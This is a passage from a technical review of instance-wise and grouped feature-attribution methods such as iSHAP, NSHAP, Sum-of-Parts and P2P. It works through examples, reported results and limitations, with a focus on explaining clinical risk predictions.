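The researchers illustrate this with one MIMIC-III patient, who has signs of serious cancer along with depression, high blood lipids and an aneurysm. FlexGPC gives positive weights to two groups and a negative weight to a third. They describe the first group as mental health problems and tumours, and the second as bleeding problems. The third removes diagnoses that the patient doesn't have, such as pancreatic cancer and blood in the stool.

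These groups are less coherent than their labels suggest. The bleeding group includes depression and high blood lipids, and depression also appears in the first group. The researchers describe two codes as mental health problems, but one of them, V66.7, is the ICD-9 code for palliative care. A group that combines palliative care, depression and cancer may well describe a real type of patient, but this differs from the published interpretation. The study does not report that clinicians checked the groups.

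Removing an absent diagnosis also has less effect than the illustration implies, because health records usually code it as 0, and multiplying 0 by any entry in the mask gives 0. Removing pancreatic cancer from the mask of a patient who doesn't have it would therefore make the explanation easier to read without changing the prediction.

The number of groups is another obstacle. Cheong and colleagues tested between 50 and 300 groups, and the selection network can give each group a weight for each patient. The illustration shows three groups, and a clinician would need to know how much of the mask they account for before relying on them as a summary of the patient.

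## How can one prediction of an existing model be split into interacting groups?

The group Interpreter and FlexGPC train their own predictors, so their groups may not describe a model that a hospital already uses. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) proposes iSHAP, which works on an existing model without retraining it. iSHAP partitions the features separately for each prediction and groups features that interact, whereas the group Interpreter groups them by redundancy.

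### One score per feature or one per combination

Suppose a model's risk score is $10ab + 5c$, where each letter is 1 if the patient has a certain finding and 0 otherwise. A patient with all three findings has a risk score of 15. If the value function treats unknown findings as absent, each finding's Shapley value is 5. The model $5a + 5b + 5c$ gives this patient the same risk score and the same Shapley values. But if finding $a$ went away, the risk score would fall by 10 in the first model and by 5 in the second.

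NSHAP avoids this problem by scoring combinations of features as well as single ones. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define a family of explanations that score every set of up to $n$ features. When $n$ equals the number of features, the score of a set $S$ is

$$\Phi_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L),$$

which is the value of the set minus the scores of all the smaller sets inside it. In the example, $\{a,b\}$ scores 10, $\{c\}$ scores 5 and the other sets score 0, which describes the model exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that a feature's Shapley value is its own score plus half of each pair's score, a third of each triple's, and so on. Here, $a$ and $b$ each receive half of 10.

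The drawback is the length of the explanation. eCARTv5's 97 features form 4,656 pairs, 147,440 triples and about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ combinations in total. Faster computation helps only partly. *ProxySPEX* reports that an earlier method can find interactions among about 1,000 features if few of them matter, although that method runs the model tens of thousands of times. A clinician would still have to make sense of a list of overlapping combinations.

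### The iSHAP objective

iSHAP gives each feature to exactly one group and looks for the partition $\Pi$ that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{S \in \Pi} v(S)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S \in \Pi} \frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}.$$

$v$ is measured relative to the average prediction, so an empty set has value 0. The first part is the squared error from adding up the groups' values as if the groups did not interact. The second part adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every pair of features in the same group. Without this penalty, putting every feature in one group would always give an error of 0. The penalty grows quickly with group size, from $3\lambda$ for a group of three features to $45\lambda$ for a group of ten.

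Three features allow five partitions. For the patient with all three findings, they score as follows.

| Groups | Sum of group values | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| {a, b}, {c} | 15 | 0 | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| {a, c}, {b} | 5 | 100 | $\lambda$ | $100 + \lambda$ |
| {b, c}, {a} | 5 | 100 | $\lambda$ | $100 + \lambda$ |
| {a, b, c} | 15 | 0 | $3\lambda$ | $3\lambda$ |

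The partition that matches the model, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, is best for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 100. Above 100, three single features are best. The group of all three ties for best only if $\lambda$ is 0. For a patient without finding $a$, three single features would be best at any positive $\lambda$, because the product contributes nothing to that patient's risk.

### From pairwise tests to a partition

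Ten features can be split into groups in 115,975 ways, and 20 features in about 52 trillion, so iSHAP first narrows the search by testing which pairs of features interact. It draws examples from the data and replaces each feature value in them with the patient's value with 50% probability. It then runs the model on these mixed examples.

For a pair $i$ and $j$, the mixtures fall into four sets: those with both of the patient's values, only $i$, only $j$, or neither. If the pair doesn't interact, the average predictions should satisfy

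$$\text{both} + \text{neither} = \text{only } i + \text{only } j.$$

A Welch's t-test, which allows the sets to have different variances, checks whether the difference between the two sides is larger than chance would explain. Using the same mixtures for every pair avoids many runs of the model.

iSHAP then builds a graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each significant interaction. Features can share a group only if a path of edges connects them. They don't need a direct edge, because $a$ and $c$ may belong together if both interact with $b$.

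The exact search scores every partition that the graph allows. The greedy search starts with single features and keeps making the merger that lowers the objective most until none helps. It is much faster but can miss an interaction that requires three features at once. In the earlier 12-point example, where risk rises only if all three features are present, merging any two leaves the squared error at 144 and adds $\lambda$. The greedy search therefore stops immediately, whereas the exact search groups all three if $\lambda$ is below 48.

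Finally, iSHAP computes Shapley values with the groups as players, as groupShapley does. In the example, $\{a,b\}$ gets 10 and $\{c\}$ gets 5. iSHAP also reports how much of a group's effect comes from interaction, by subtracting the members' separate values from the group's value. For $\{a,b\}$, this is $10 - 0 - 0 = 10$.

### When additivity fails

Xu and colleagues prove that two features never share a group in the best partition if the value function is additive for them. To infer this from pairwise tests, they assume that if $v(A \cup B) = v(A) + v(B)$ for two sets of features, the same holds for any subsets $A' \subseteq A$ and $B' \subseteq B$. They justify this assumption for models that are the sum of a function of $A$ and a function of $B$, if they use the marginal value function or the features are independent.

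This justification doesn't hold when the value function is conditional and the features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of a model that adds two features, $x_1 + x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is 0.8 and both equal 1, each feature has a value of 1.8 alone, but the pair has a value of 2. iSHAP would compute a squared error of $(2 - 3.6)^2 = 2.56$ and group the features for any $\lambda$ below 2.56, although they don't interact in the model. The marginal version gives each feature a value of 1, so there is no error. This is another reason to use the marginal version when explaining an existing model.

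The assumption can also fail when effects cancel, even if the features are independent. For example, suppose the model is $10ab - 10cd$ and a patient has all four findings. The prediction is 0 and every feature alone is worth 0, so a grouping into single features has no error and no penalty. The method therefore chooses this grouping at any positive $\lambda$, and the explanation shows neither interaction. The graph would still show edges between $a$ and $b$ and between $c$ and $d$, so it is useful to read it alongside the groups.

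### Tests of recovery and accuracy

To test whether iSHAP finds real interactions, Xu and colleagues generated random models with 4 to 100 features. Each model added together functions of separate feature groups, such as a product or the sine of a weighted sum. They explained 100 predictions for each setting, with $\lambda = 0.005$ and a significance level of 0.01. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true groups and reports few false ones.

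iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than NSHAP for up to 10 features, beyond which NSHAP exceeded the limit of ten minutes per explanation. The greedy search did almost as well as the exact one. Removing the pairwise test showed how much it contributes: with it, the F1 score was 47% higher for the greedy search and 20% higher for the exact search. The test also cut running time by 53% and 95%.

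These conditions suited iSHAP because the features were independent and the true groups never overlapped, as a partition requires. NSHAP doesn't produce a partition, so the researchers had to treat its highest-scoring sets as its answer. As the number of features grew, iSHAP also found fewer complete groups, though it often recovered some of the pairs inside them.

A second experiment used seven real datasets and five types of model. The researchers combined two examples into a new one by taking each feature's value from one or the other, then predicted the model's output by adding up the matching explanation scores. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions. iSHAP scored above 0.9 for support vector machines and random forests. On a credit dataset it scored 0.9, while SHAP, NSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around each example) scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

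This lead is hard to interpret because iSHAP can't predict a mixture that splits one of its groups. In the three-feature example, it has one score for $\{a,b\}$ and none for a mixture that takes $a$ from one patient and $b$ from another. The researchers redrew the mixtures until none split a group. Larger groups make this test easier. If one group contains every feature, the only permitted "mixtures" are the two original examples, which iSHAP predicts perfectly. The result shows that iSHAP's scores add up well when its groups stay intact, but not that they predict the effect of changing one feature within a group.

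### Bike rentals and a patient with COVID-19

In one example, a model predicts high demand for bicycles on a Saturday. In the SHAP explanation, winter raises demand and a mild temperature lowers it, which seems backwards. NSHAP gives non-zero scores to 751 of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten features. iSHAP gives two interacting groups. The first is season, humidity and temperature (a dry day that is warm for winter), and the second is weekday and wind speed (a Saturday with little wind).

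NSHAP gives season, temperature and humidity individual scores of +303, −702 and +600, and their combinations add another 423. The weather group replaces these seven scores with a single value of 623 rentals. But some equally large interactions are between a feature in the group and one outside it, including −153 between month and temperature, and +151 between humidity and the "feels-like" temperature.

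The medical example uses data from 1,540 people in hospital with COVID-19. Xu and colleagues trained a random forest to predict survival and explained its prediction for a 55-year-old with hypertension and diabetes. The table shows the main effects in percentage points.

| | SHAP | iSHAP: separate effects | iSHAP: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 55, hypertension and diabetes | +28.1, +7.1 and −3.6 | +10.2 | +18.6 |
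| No high blood lipids and no coronary artery disease | −0.2 and +7.3 | +4.5 | +1.9 |

The greedy version of iSHAP took less than a second. NSHAP took 30 minutes and produced 2,516 scores, one for each set of up to four of the 16 features.

iSHAP explains why hypertension, a known risk factor, appears to help in the SHAP column: its score includes part of an interaction with age. The researchers' interpretation is that hypertension and diabetes do less harm at 55 than in the older patients who make up much of the dataset. That can't account for the whole interaction. NSHAP scores hypertension at −0.3 and diabetes at −4.7 alone, so removing their harm entirely would add only about 5 points, not 18.6. At this age, the model must treat the two conditions as favourable. One possible reason is that younger people without chronic illness came to hospital only when their infection was severe. In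 that case the model has learned a pattern in admissions, and a clinician would be right to distrust it.

The groups also leave out race, even though the NSHAP scores show large interactions between race and the members of the first group. Six of these scores range from −9.0 to +7.5 points, but they add up to only −4.5. Because iSHAP's objective depends only on the total, offsetting interactions do little to favor adding race to the group. An institution checking the model for racial bias would want to see these interactions. Some may be noise, since Bordt and von Luxburg found that estimating NSHAP scores from too few samples can create false interactions.

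In a user study in the conference version of the paper (Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken, 2025), people perceived iSHAP as more interpretable and trustworthy. But perception isn't enough, because a short explanation can seem convincing even when it leaves out something important, as the COVID-19 case shows.

### Settings that change the groups

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the prediction. If only one pair interacts, iSHAP groups it when the square of the interaction exceeds $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the interaction must therefore be larger than about 0.07. That is 7 percentage points if the model gives risk as a probability, but 0.07 of a percentage point if it gives risk in per cent. Changing the units could therefore change the groups for the same model and patient. An analyst could avoid this by choosing the smallest interaction worth reporting and setting $\lambda$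 to its square.

The significance level matters more as the number of features grows, because the published algorithm does not correct each pair's p-value for the number of tests. With 97 features and a level of 0.01, a model with no interactions would produce about 47 false edges for every patient. A false edge only permits a merger, which iSHAP can still reject based on its objective, but random errors in the estimated values may lead it to accept some of these mergers. A stricter level would remove most false edges but would also miss weak interactions. Since the mixtures are random, running iSHAP several times for the same patient to see whether the groups change would also be sensible.

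iSHAP's groups can't overlap, and no setting makes up for this. In the model $10ab + 10bc$, feature $b$ interacts with both $a$ and $c$, but the model has no product of $a$ and $c$ alone. For a patient with all three findings, iSHAP puts all three features in one group if $\lambda$ is below 50. If $\lambda$ is between 50 and 300, it pairs $b$ with either $a$ or $c$, and the two choices score equally well. The single group doesn't show that there are two separate interactions, and either pair leaves one of them out.

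*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also merges overlapping interactions into separate components, to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. Two features are in the same component exactly when a chain of overlapping interactions connects them. Merging is harmless for finding this set because it doesn't change the model's output. But the components could be unhelpful as an explanation, since a long chain might put most of a patient's record in one group. Xu and colleagues plan to allow several interactions per feature in future work.

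### Substitution or switching off

Even if the groups are right, the size and sign of an interaction don't show how its members work together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) shows that a negative interaction can have two opposite meanings. Suppose that half of all patients have high lactate and, independently, half have a high heart rate. One model raises an alert if either is high, and a patient has both. Another model raises an alert only if both are high, and a different patient has high lactate but a normal heart rate. The table shows changes in the probability of an alert.

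| | Either is enough, patient has both | Both needed, patient has only high lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of learning lactate first | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Effect of learning lactate after heart rate | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of learning heart rate first | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first case, heart rate substitutes for lactate, so the alert would continue even if lactate returned to normal. In the second, the normal heart rate removes the effect of lactate, and the alert would start if heart rate rose. iSHAP would report a group with an interaction of −0.25 for both patients. The cases differ in the last row, where heart rate alone moves the prediction in the same direction as lactate for one patient and in the opposite direction for the other.

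Oh turns this comparison into six labels for how a feature acts in one prediction:

- **Inactive:** it has no effect large enough to matter.
- **Standalone:** its effect is about the same with or without the patient's other values.
- **Amplified:** the other values strengthen its effect.
- **Redundant:** the other values weaken its effect but largely reproduce it themselves.
- **Gated:** the other values weaken its effect or switch it off without replacing it.
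- **Reversed:** the other values change its direction.

Lactate is redundant for the first patient and gated for the second. The two measurements are independent, so this redundancy concerns only the prediction.

On models trained on synthetic data, interaction scores alone never identified a redundant or gated feature correctly. Oh's method identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones, and was right in 86% to 88% of all cases. Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction scores and the combined effect of the other features worked about as well. The improvement therefore comes from including that combined effect, which existing software could add.

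On four real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of nearly equal SHAP scores had different labels, so the distinction is common in practice. The labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that matters. They describe how a feature relates to all the others together, but not which ones it interacts with. iSHAP's groups could supply that information. Oh did not test whether the labels help people make better decisions.

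## Can a model be built to predict only from groups it picks for each input?

iSHAP explains a prediction that a model has already made, so its groups can leave out interactions that the model used. A self-attributing model avoids this gap by computing the prediction from the groups themselves. *Sum-of-Parts* defines such a model as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i}),$$

where $x_{G_i}$ contains only the features in group $G_i$, $h$ turns them into an output, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the group's weight. Each term is one group's contribution, and the contributions always add up exactly to the prediction.

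The groups can be of any size. Neural additive models have a separate term for each feature. BagNet, an image classifier, uses fixed square patches. FRESH, a text model, predicts from a single selected set of words.

### Why single-feature terms can fall short

Suppose a model outputs $x_1x_2$, where each feature is 1 if the patient has a certain finding and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both findings, the output is 1, and removing either finding lowers it to 0. To predict the effect of each single removal, each feature needs a score of 1. Adding those scores predicts a drop of 2 when both findings are removed, but the output falls by only 1. Scores of 1/2 predict the correct drop for removing both findings but are off by 1/2 for removing either one alone. For any choice of scores, the errors over all possible removals add up to at least 1. A single group that contains both features and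 loses its score of 1 when either is removed makes no errors.

*Sum-of-Parts* proves a lower bound of this kind for products of any number of features. It proves another for adding features to a blank input when the output is the sum of two overlapping products. The smallest case is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, where single-feature scores have a total error of at least 2. The groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have zero error if each group's score is counted only when all its features are present. Any polynomial needs at most as many groups as it has terms.

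The researchers calculated these bounds for up to 20 features and found that the total error grows exponentially. This total overstates the problem because the number of possible removals doubles with every added feature. For a product of 20 features, the smallest possible total is 184,755 over about a million removals, an average of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two features.

The theorems are about interactions between features. They assume nothing about how features vary together, although the researchers describe the problem as one of correlated features. They also concern how well the scores predict the effect of removing features, not how accurate the model is. For example, a model that sets its weights after reading the whole record can compute $x_1x_2$ exactly with the single term $\theta_1(x)\,x_1$, where $\theta_1(x) = x_2$, but this term attributes the whole prediction to feature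 1.

Models for tables can stay accurate without groups by adjusting to each input. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) propose one such model, TICL³, in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. It starts with one linear model for the whole dataset. For each new example, it uses a pretrained model to find similar training examples, then fits a linear correction to them. Each prediction is a sum of single-feature terms with coefficients specific to that example. Across 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ scored on average 1.1 percentage points below the pretrained model, and it beat CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, in 266. For tables, then, groups are more useful for describing joint effects than for improving accuracy.

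### How Sum-of-Parts forms and weighs its groups

*Sum-of-Parts* turns an existing model, the backbone, into a self-attributing one:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x).$$

Here $g_i$ is the mask for group $i$, $h$ is the backbone, and $c_i$ is the group's weight. The calculation has three steps:

1. A group generator reads the whole input and scores every feature for every group. The top 20% of features for a group become its members, so a feature can belong to several groups.
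2. The backbone makes a separate prediction from each group, with all other features set to 0. Its own weights stay frozen.
3. A group selector reads the backbone's internal representation of each masked input and assigns the weights. They are never negative, they add up to 1, and many are exactly 0.

If three groups lead to outputs of 4, 1 and 2, and their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the prediction is 3.1. The first group contributes 2.8 and the second 0.3.

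Training needs only the correct answers for the task, not examples of good groups. The 20% cutoff is a yes/no choice, so it blocks the training signal. Training therefore multiplies each group's output by the difference between the generator's scores for the chosen features and its scores for the rest. When a group's prediction helps, training raises the scores of the chosen features relative to the rest. Unlike with relaxed sampling, the backbone receives no information about a hidden feature's value within that group.

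The theorem about groups doesn't guarantee that this design will work well. Since the weights add up to 1, the output is a weighted average of the groups' predictions. Suppose the backbone computes $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ perfectly and all three features are 1. The groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ each give 1, so their weighted average is also 1. The right answer is 2, and the method would need a group with all three features to reach it.

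### What the conversion costs in accuracy

The researchers tested the method on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of the universe's mass (CosmoGrid) and questions about written passages (MultiRC), with up to 20 groups per input. For comparison, they turned existing explanation methods such as SHAP into simple self-attributing models by running the backbone on only the 20% of features each method scored highest. They also compared the method with XDNN, an image network built so that its output splits exactly among pixels.

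| | ImageNet-S, error | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the whole input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| *Sum-of-Parts* | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| Top 20% of features by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |
| XDNN | 87.1% | – | – |

*Sum-of-Parts* had the lowest error of the self-attributing models on both image tasks, and on MultiRC it tied with a converted version of RISE, another explanation method. But converting the backbone nearly tripled its error on photographs and on the mass maps. Few hospitals would accept that much more error for a clearer explanation.

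The comparison also favours the new method, because the SHAP version uses only a fifth of each image, while the new method's 20 groups can together cover all of it. Going from two groups to five cut the error on photographs by 6 percentage points, and adding more barely helped. Five groups of 20% are just enough to cover a whole image if they don't overlap, so part of the advantage may come from using more of the input. FRESH also had to use the frozen backbone here, although it normally trains a new predictor on the selected words.

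The groups matched objects in the photographs fairly well. Their overlap with the labelled object, measured as the shared area divided by the area the two cover together, was 0.63, against 0.51 for the best competing method. The groups also contained more of the object when the prediction was right (64.9%) than when it was wrong (57.3%), which could help someone looking for models that rely on backgrounds. In a separate test, paid online workers saw highlighted groups for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Their accuracy was similar for most methods, and no method was clearly best.

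### What the groups showed about the universe

In the cosmology example from the first section, voids had an average weight of 50.7% in predictions of the universe's matter density and 41.5% in predictions of its clumpiness. For clusters, the averages were 34.0% and 28.5%. Many voids had a weight of 100%, so the whole prediction came from that one group, while most clusters supplied only part of a prediction. An earlier study also found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

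The researchers point out that voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, which may explain why they predict better. The weights exactly describe the converted model, but that model's error is almost three times that of the original network. A network that sees the whole map at once might rely on different structures.

### From Pixels to Perception: choosing among ready-made regions

Vandenhirtz and Vogt don't ask a network to learn which pixels belong together. Their method, P2P, starts with a fixed superpixel algorithm, which divides each image into about 100 regions of neighbouring, similar pixels. A selector network then learns which regions to keep, and a classifier learns to predict from those regions alone. For an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with regions $R_1, \dots, R_D$, the aim is to maximise

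$$p(y \mid x_m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j=1}^{D} m_j |R_j| \le \tau,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the selector keeps region $j$, $|R_j|$ is the region's size in pixels, and $x_m$ is the image with the other regions blacked out. The budget $\tau$ is the largest share of the image that the classifier may see. It counts pixels because counting regions would encourage the selector to pick large ones.

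Training uses relaxed sampling and adds a penalty of $-\log(1-\bar{p})$ when $\bar{p}$, the expected share of pixels kept, exceeds the budget. With a budget of 0.4, the penalty before weighting is 0.69 for keeping half the image and zero for keeping 0.4 or less. The selector also learns a short list of numbers for each region, and regions with similar lists tend to be kept or dropped together.

Some images need more evidence than others, so training draws a random budget between 5% and 100% for every image. For a new image, P2P starts with a small budget and raises it in steps until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least 0.99 (0.8 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes). This rule depends on how certain the classifier is, not on which class is most probable. If P2P instead looked for a small mask to support a class it had already predicted from the whole image, the prediction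 would no longer be based on the mask.

A similar rule for patients would give short explanations in clear cases and longer ones in difficult cases. But the classifier's certainty must be justified, because an overconfident classifier would stop before it reached evidence against its prediction.

### Accuracy and overlap with the object

All figures in the table below are percentages. Overlap is the share of kept pixels that lie on the labelled object. COMET also learns masks, but it dims the less important parts of an image instead of removing them. COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 are photograph collections with ten and nine classes, respectively. On average, P2P kept about 20% of each image in CIFAR-10, 40% in COCO-10, 50% in ImageNet and 30% in ImageNet-9.

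| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | COCO-10, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet-9, accuracy | COCO-10, overlap | ImageNet-9, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 94.5 | – | – |
| P2P | 94.5 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 94.4 | 47.0 | 69.3 |
| COMET | 94.4 | 88.4 | 70.9 | 94.1 | 36.4 | 63.7 |
| REAL-X | 90.4 | 84.0 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 33.3 | 56.1 |
| Evenly spaced pixels | 94.6 | 86.8 | 70.7 | 93.9 | – | – |

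P2P lost almost no accuracy on three of the four datasets and 2.5 points on ImageNet. An evenly spaced grid of pixels did nearly as well, although it doesn't show which parts of the image matter. High accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, which is why Vandenhirtz and Vogt hide whole regions. Dimming has a related problem. When they inverted COMET's masks, so that the supposedly least important parts were the brightest, accuracy on COCO-10 fell only from 88.4% to 88.0%, evidently because the classifier could still use the dimmed parts.

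P2P had the highest overlap on both datasets, where choosing pixels at random would score only 25.5% and 38.5%, but more than half of the pixels it kept in COCO-10 were background. Some of that background may be informative. Vandenhirtz and Vogt suggest, for example, that teddy bears and pillows could be a clue that an image shows a bed. To rule out such clues, they used images with objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. P2P's overlap rose to 83.0%, against 22.9% by chance, but COMET did about as well (82.9%).

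The required certainty controls how much of the image P2P keeps. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 on COCO-10 reduced the share kept from 41.7% to 21.4% and raised the overlap from 47.0% to 55.0%, but accuracy dropped from 89.5% to 82.9%.

### What each method learns

| | *Sum-of-Parts* | P2P |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which features belong together | A trained network, for each input | A fixed algorithm, for each image |
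| Can groups overlap? | Yes | No |
| Predictor | An existing model, frozen | A classifier trained on masked images |
| Prediction | Weighted average over the groups | One prediction from all kept regions together |

Both methods produce instance-wise groups, but only *Sum-of-Parts* learns what belongs in each group. It can group distant parts of an image together, while P2P can't correct a region that its superpixel algorithm has drawn badly. This may matter little for photographs, since using a different superpixel algorithm barely changed P2P's results.

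P2P gives less detail about how the evidence combines. Its classifier receives all the kept regions at once, so the mask doesn't show how much each region contributed or whether any of them interacted. Using the regions together may also be why P2P stays so accurate. The frozen backbone in *Sum-of-Parts*, by contrast, has to predict from a fifth of the features at a time, without any training on such inputs.

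An explanation can also use learned groups while staying separate from the prediction. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) leaves an image model unchanged and approximates its decisions with a scorecard. An image earns points for each learned part, such as wheels or windows, that covers enough of it. It needs 5 points to count as a school bus, and in one example a bus earned 14 and an ambulance 2. The parts have the same meaning in every image, so an institution can review one card per class. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the cards agreed with the model 98.4% of the time, with accepted and rejected images weighted equally. But most rejected images were easy to reject. When beagles and school buses were tested against the classes most similar to them according to the model, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. A self-attributing model's predictions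 can't differ from its explanation in this way, but to get that guarantee a hospital would have to replace its existing model and validate the new one.

### Obstacles in clinical tables

Neither team tested its method on clinical tables. Superpixels depend on pixels having neighbours, and the columns of a patient record have no natural order. A hospital could group the columns by organ system instead, but that grouping would be global, and only the scores would vary between patients.

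Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *TIR-EC*, using emergency department records. They trained a language model that starts with a patient's demographics, first vital signs and main complaint. Before estimating a risk, the model can make up to 12 requests for more information, choosing from 18 predefined feature groups. Its AUROC averaged 0.746 over three tasks, against 0.688 for XGBoost, a standard tree-based method. When the researchers limited how many groups the model could open, its own choices led to better predictions than random ones. However, training rewarded the model for matching one list of useful groups per task, which gave little direct incentive to tailor the choice to each patient.

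The groups that the language model opens show what information it could have used, but it may not have used all of it. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the model's requests and written reasoning as a faithful explanation. P2P's masks have the same limitation, because a region can be visible to the classifier without affecting its output.

*Sum-of-Parts* gives each group a contribution, but the groups can overlap, which makes the contributions hard to use. With eCARTv5's 97 features, each group would have about 19, and respiratory rate could appear in many of the 20 groups, so no single number would measure how much it mattered. TICL³ is easier to summarise, because an analyst can add up its single-feature terms by organ system and get exact totals for the linear score.

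Each group's output is also a prediction from part of the record, not a change from the average patient's risk. Suppose the average risk is 5%, and two equally weighted groups give predictions of 60% and 20%. The combined prediction is 40%. The second group's prediction is four times the average risk, yet including it lowers the combined prediction from 60% to 40%.

Hiding features can distort those outputs too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image model that correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour was still visible. *Sum-of-Parts* acknowledges the risk but says modern transformers, a common type of neural network, should cope well with hidden patches, although the tumour model was also a transformer.

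Sridhar and colleagues found similar distortions in XGBoost models of clinical tables. On two of the three datasets, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made them worse. A simple linear correction to the model's outputs reduced them, and a hospital could apply the same correction to a frozen backbone. Without a correction, the model might predict a low risk from one group only because the abnormal results are in other groups. For example, if the features are standardised, setting a hidden creatinine result to 0 replaces it with the average value.

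The explanation also leaves out how the model chose its groups. The generator in *Sum-of-Parts* and the selector in P2P both process the whole input before choosing groups, so the choice itself could carry information about the answer. Similarly, the terms in TICL³ don't show why it treated certain past patients as similar to the new one.

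## When do global and instance-wise groupings give different explanations?

A global grouping is the special case of an instance-wise grouping in which every example gets the same groups. A method that is free to choose groups for each patient could always choose the same ones, so its best possible result is at least as good as the best fixed grouping. If $L(x, \Pi)$ measures how badly partition $\Pi$ explains the prediction for example $x$, then

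$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_{\Pi} L(x, \Pi)\bigr] \;\leq\; \min_{\Pi} \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x, \Pi)\bigr].$$

The left side uses the best partition for each example, and the right side uses one partition for all examples. They are equal only if a single partition is best for almost every example. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about choosing which features to show a person deciding a case, where choosing separately for each case can strictly outperform using one fixed subset.

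The inequality holds for the best possible groupings, but it may not hold for the groupings a method learns from limited data. With three features, a global method picks one of five partitions. An instance-wise method picks a partition for each patient, so with 1,000 patients it has $5^{1000}$ possible combinations and can fit noise far more easily. Instance-wise grouping also makes patients' explanations harder to compare. Xiao and colleagues describe fully instance-wise selection as expressive but lacking global interpretability.

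### Two patients with the same scores

Suppose a model predicts patient P's risk in percentage points as $10ab + 5c$, the formula from the iSHAP example, where each letter stands for a finding. For patient Q, who is in another clinical context, such as just after surgery, it uses $5a + 10bc$. Both patients have all three findings, so the model predicts a risk of 15 points for both. The value function again treats unknown findings as absent and holds the context fixed.

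| | Patient P | Patient Q |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 5, 5 and 5 | 5, 5 and 5 |
| groupShapley scores of the fixed groups {a, b} and {c} | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Instance-wise groups and their scores | {a, b} 10, {c} 5 | {a} 5, {b, c} 10 |
| Fall in risk if $a$ goes away | 10 | 5 |
| Fall in risk if $c$ goes away | 5 | 10 |

Only the instance-wise groups show why $c$ matters twice as much for Q as for P. If $c$ were a low potassium level, correcting it would lower the predicted risk by 10 points for Q and 5 points for P, but the first two rows of the table are the same for both patients.

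A different fixed partition wouldn't help. groupShapley splits the product of two features equally between their groups, so its scores for P and Q are the same under all five partitions. If we also require that no interaction crosses a group boundary, the only partition that works for both patients puts all three features in one group, because $a$ and $b$ must be together for P, and $b$ and $c$ must be together for Q. That group's score is 15 for both patients, which is just the total risk.

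This is partly due to the choice of score. If we remove whole groups instead of averaging over orderings, the fixed groups {a, b} and {c} score 10 and 5 for P but 15 and 10 for Q. Moradi proposes checking for interaction between two groups by taking the effect of removing both and subtracting the effects of removing each one alone. This gives $15 - 10 - 5 = 0$ for P and $15 - 15 - 10 = -10$ for Q. Moradi looks for positive values, but a product gives a negative one because removing either factor removes the whole product. A hospital with fixed groups could run this check on every patient and treat any value far from zero, positive or negative, as a sign that the groups separate features that interact.

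### Why the context has to stay fixed

The groups for P and Q depend on comparing each patient with others in the same context. Suppose instead that the value function treats the context as one more unknown, and that half of all patients are in each context. Until the context is known, the expected risk is the average of the two formulas, $5ab + 5bc + 2.5a + 2.5c$. Both patients then seem to have two interactions of 5 points each, although each has a single interaction of 10 points. With the context as a fourth feature, iSHAP's objective would put $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one group for both patients at any $\lambda$ below 6.25.

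*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that ordinary Shapley values have the same problem. One of the paper's models has six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It outputs $x_1 + x_2$ if $x_6$ is negative or zero, and $x_3 + x_4$ if $x_6$ is positive. Suppose $x_6$ is negative and the first four features equal 1. Changing $x_3$ would not affect this prediction, but its Shapley value is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for $x_1$. $x_3$ gets this credit because it comes before $x_6$ in half of the orderings, when the calculation still allows for a positive $x_6$.

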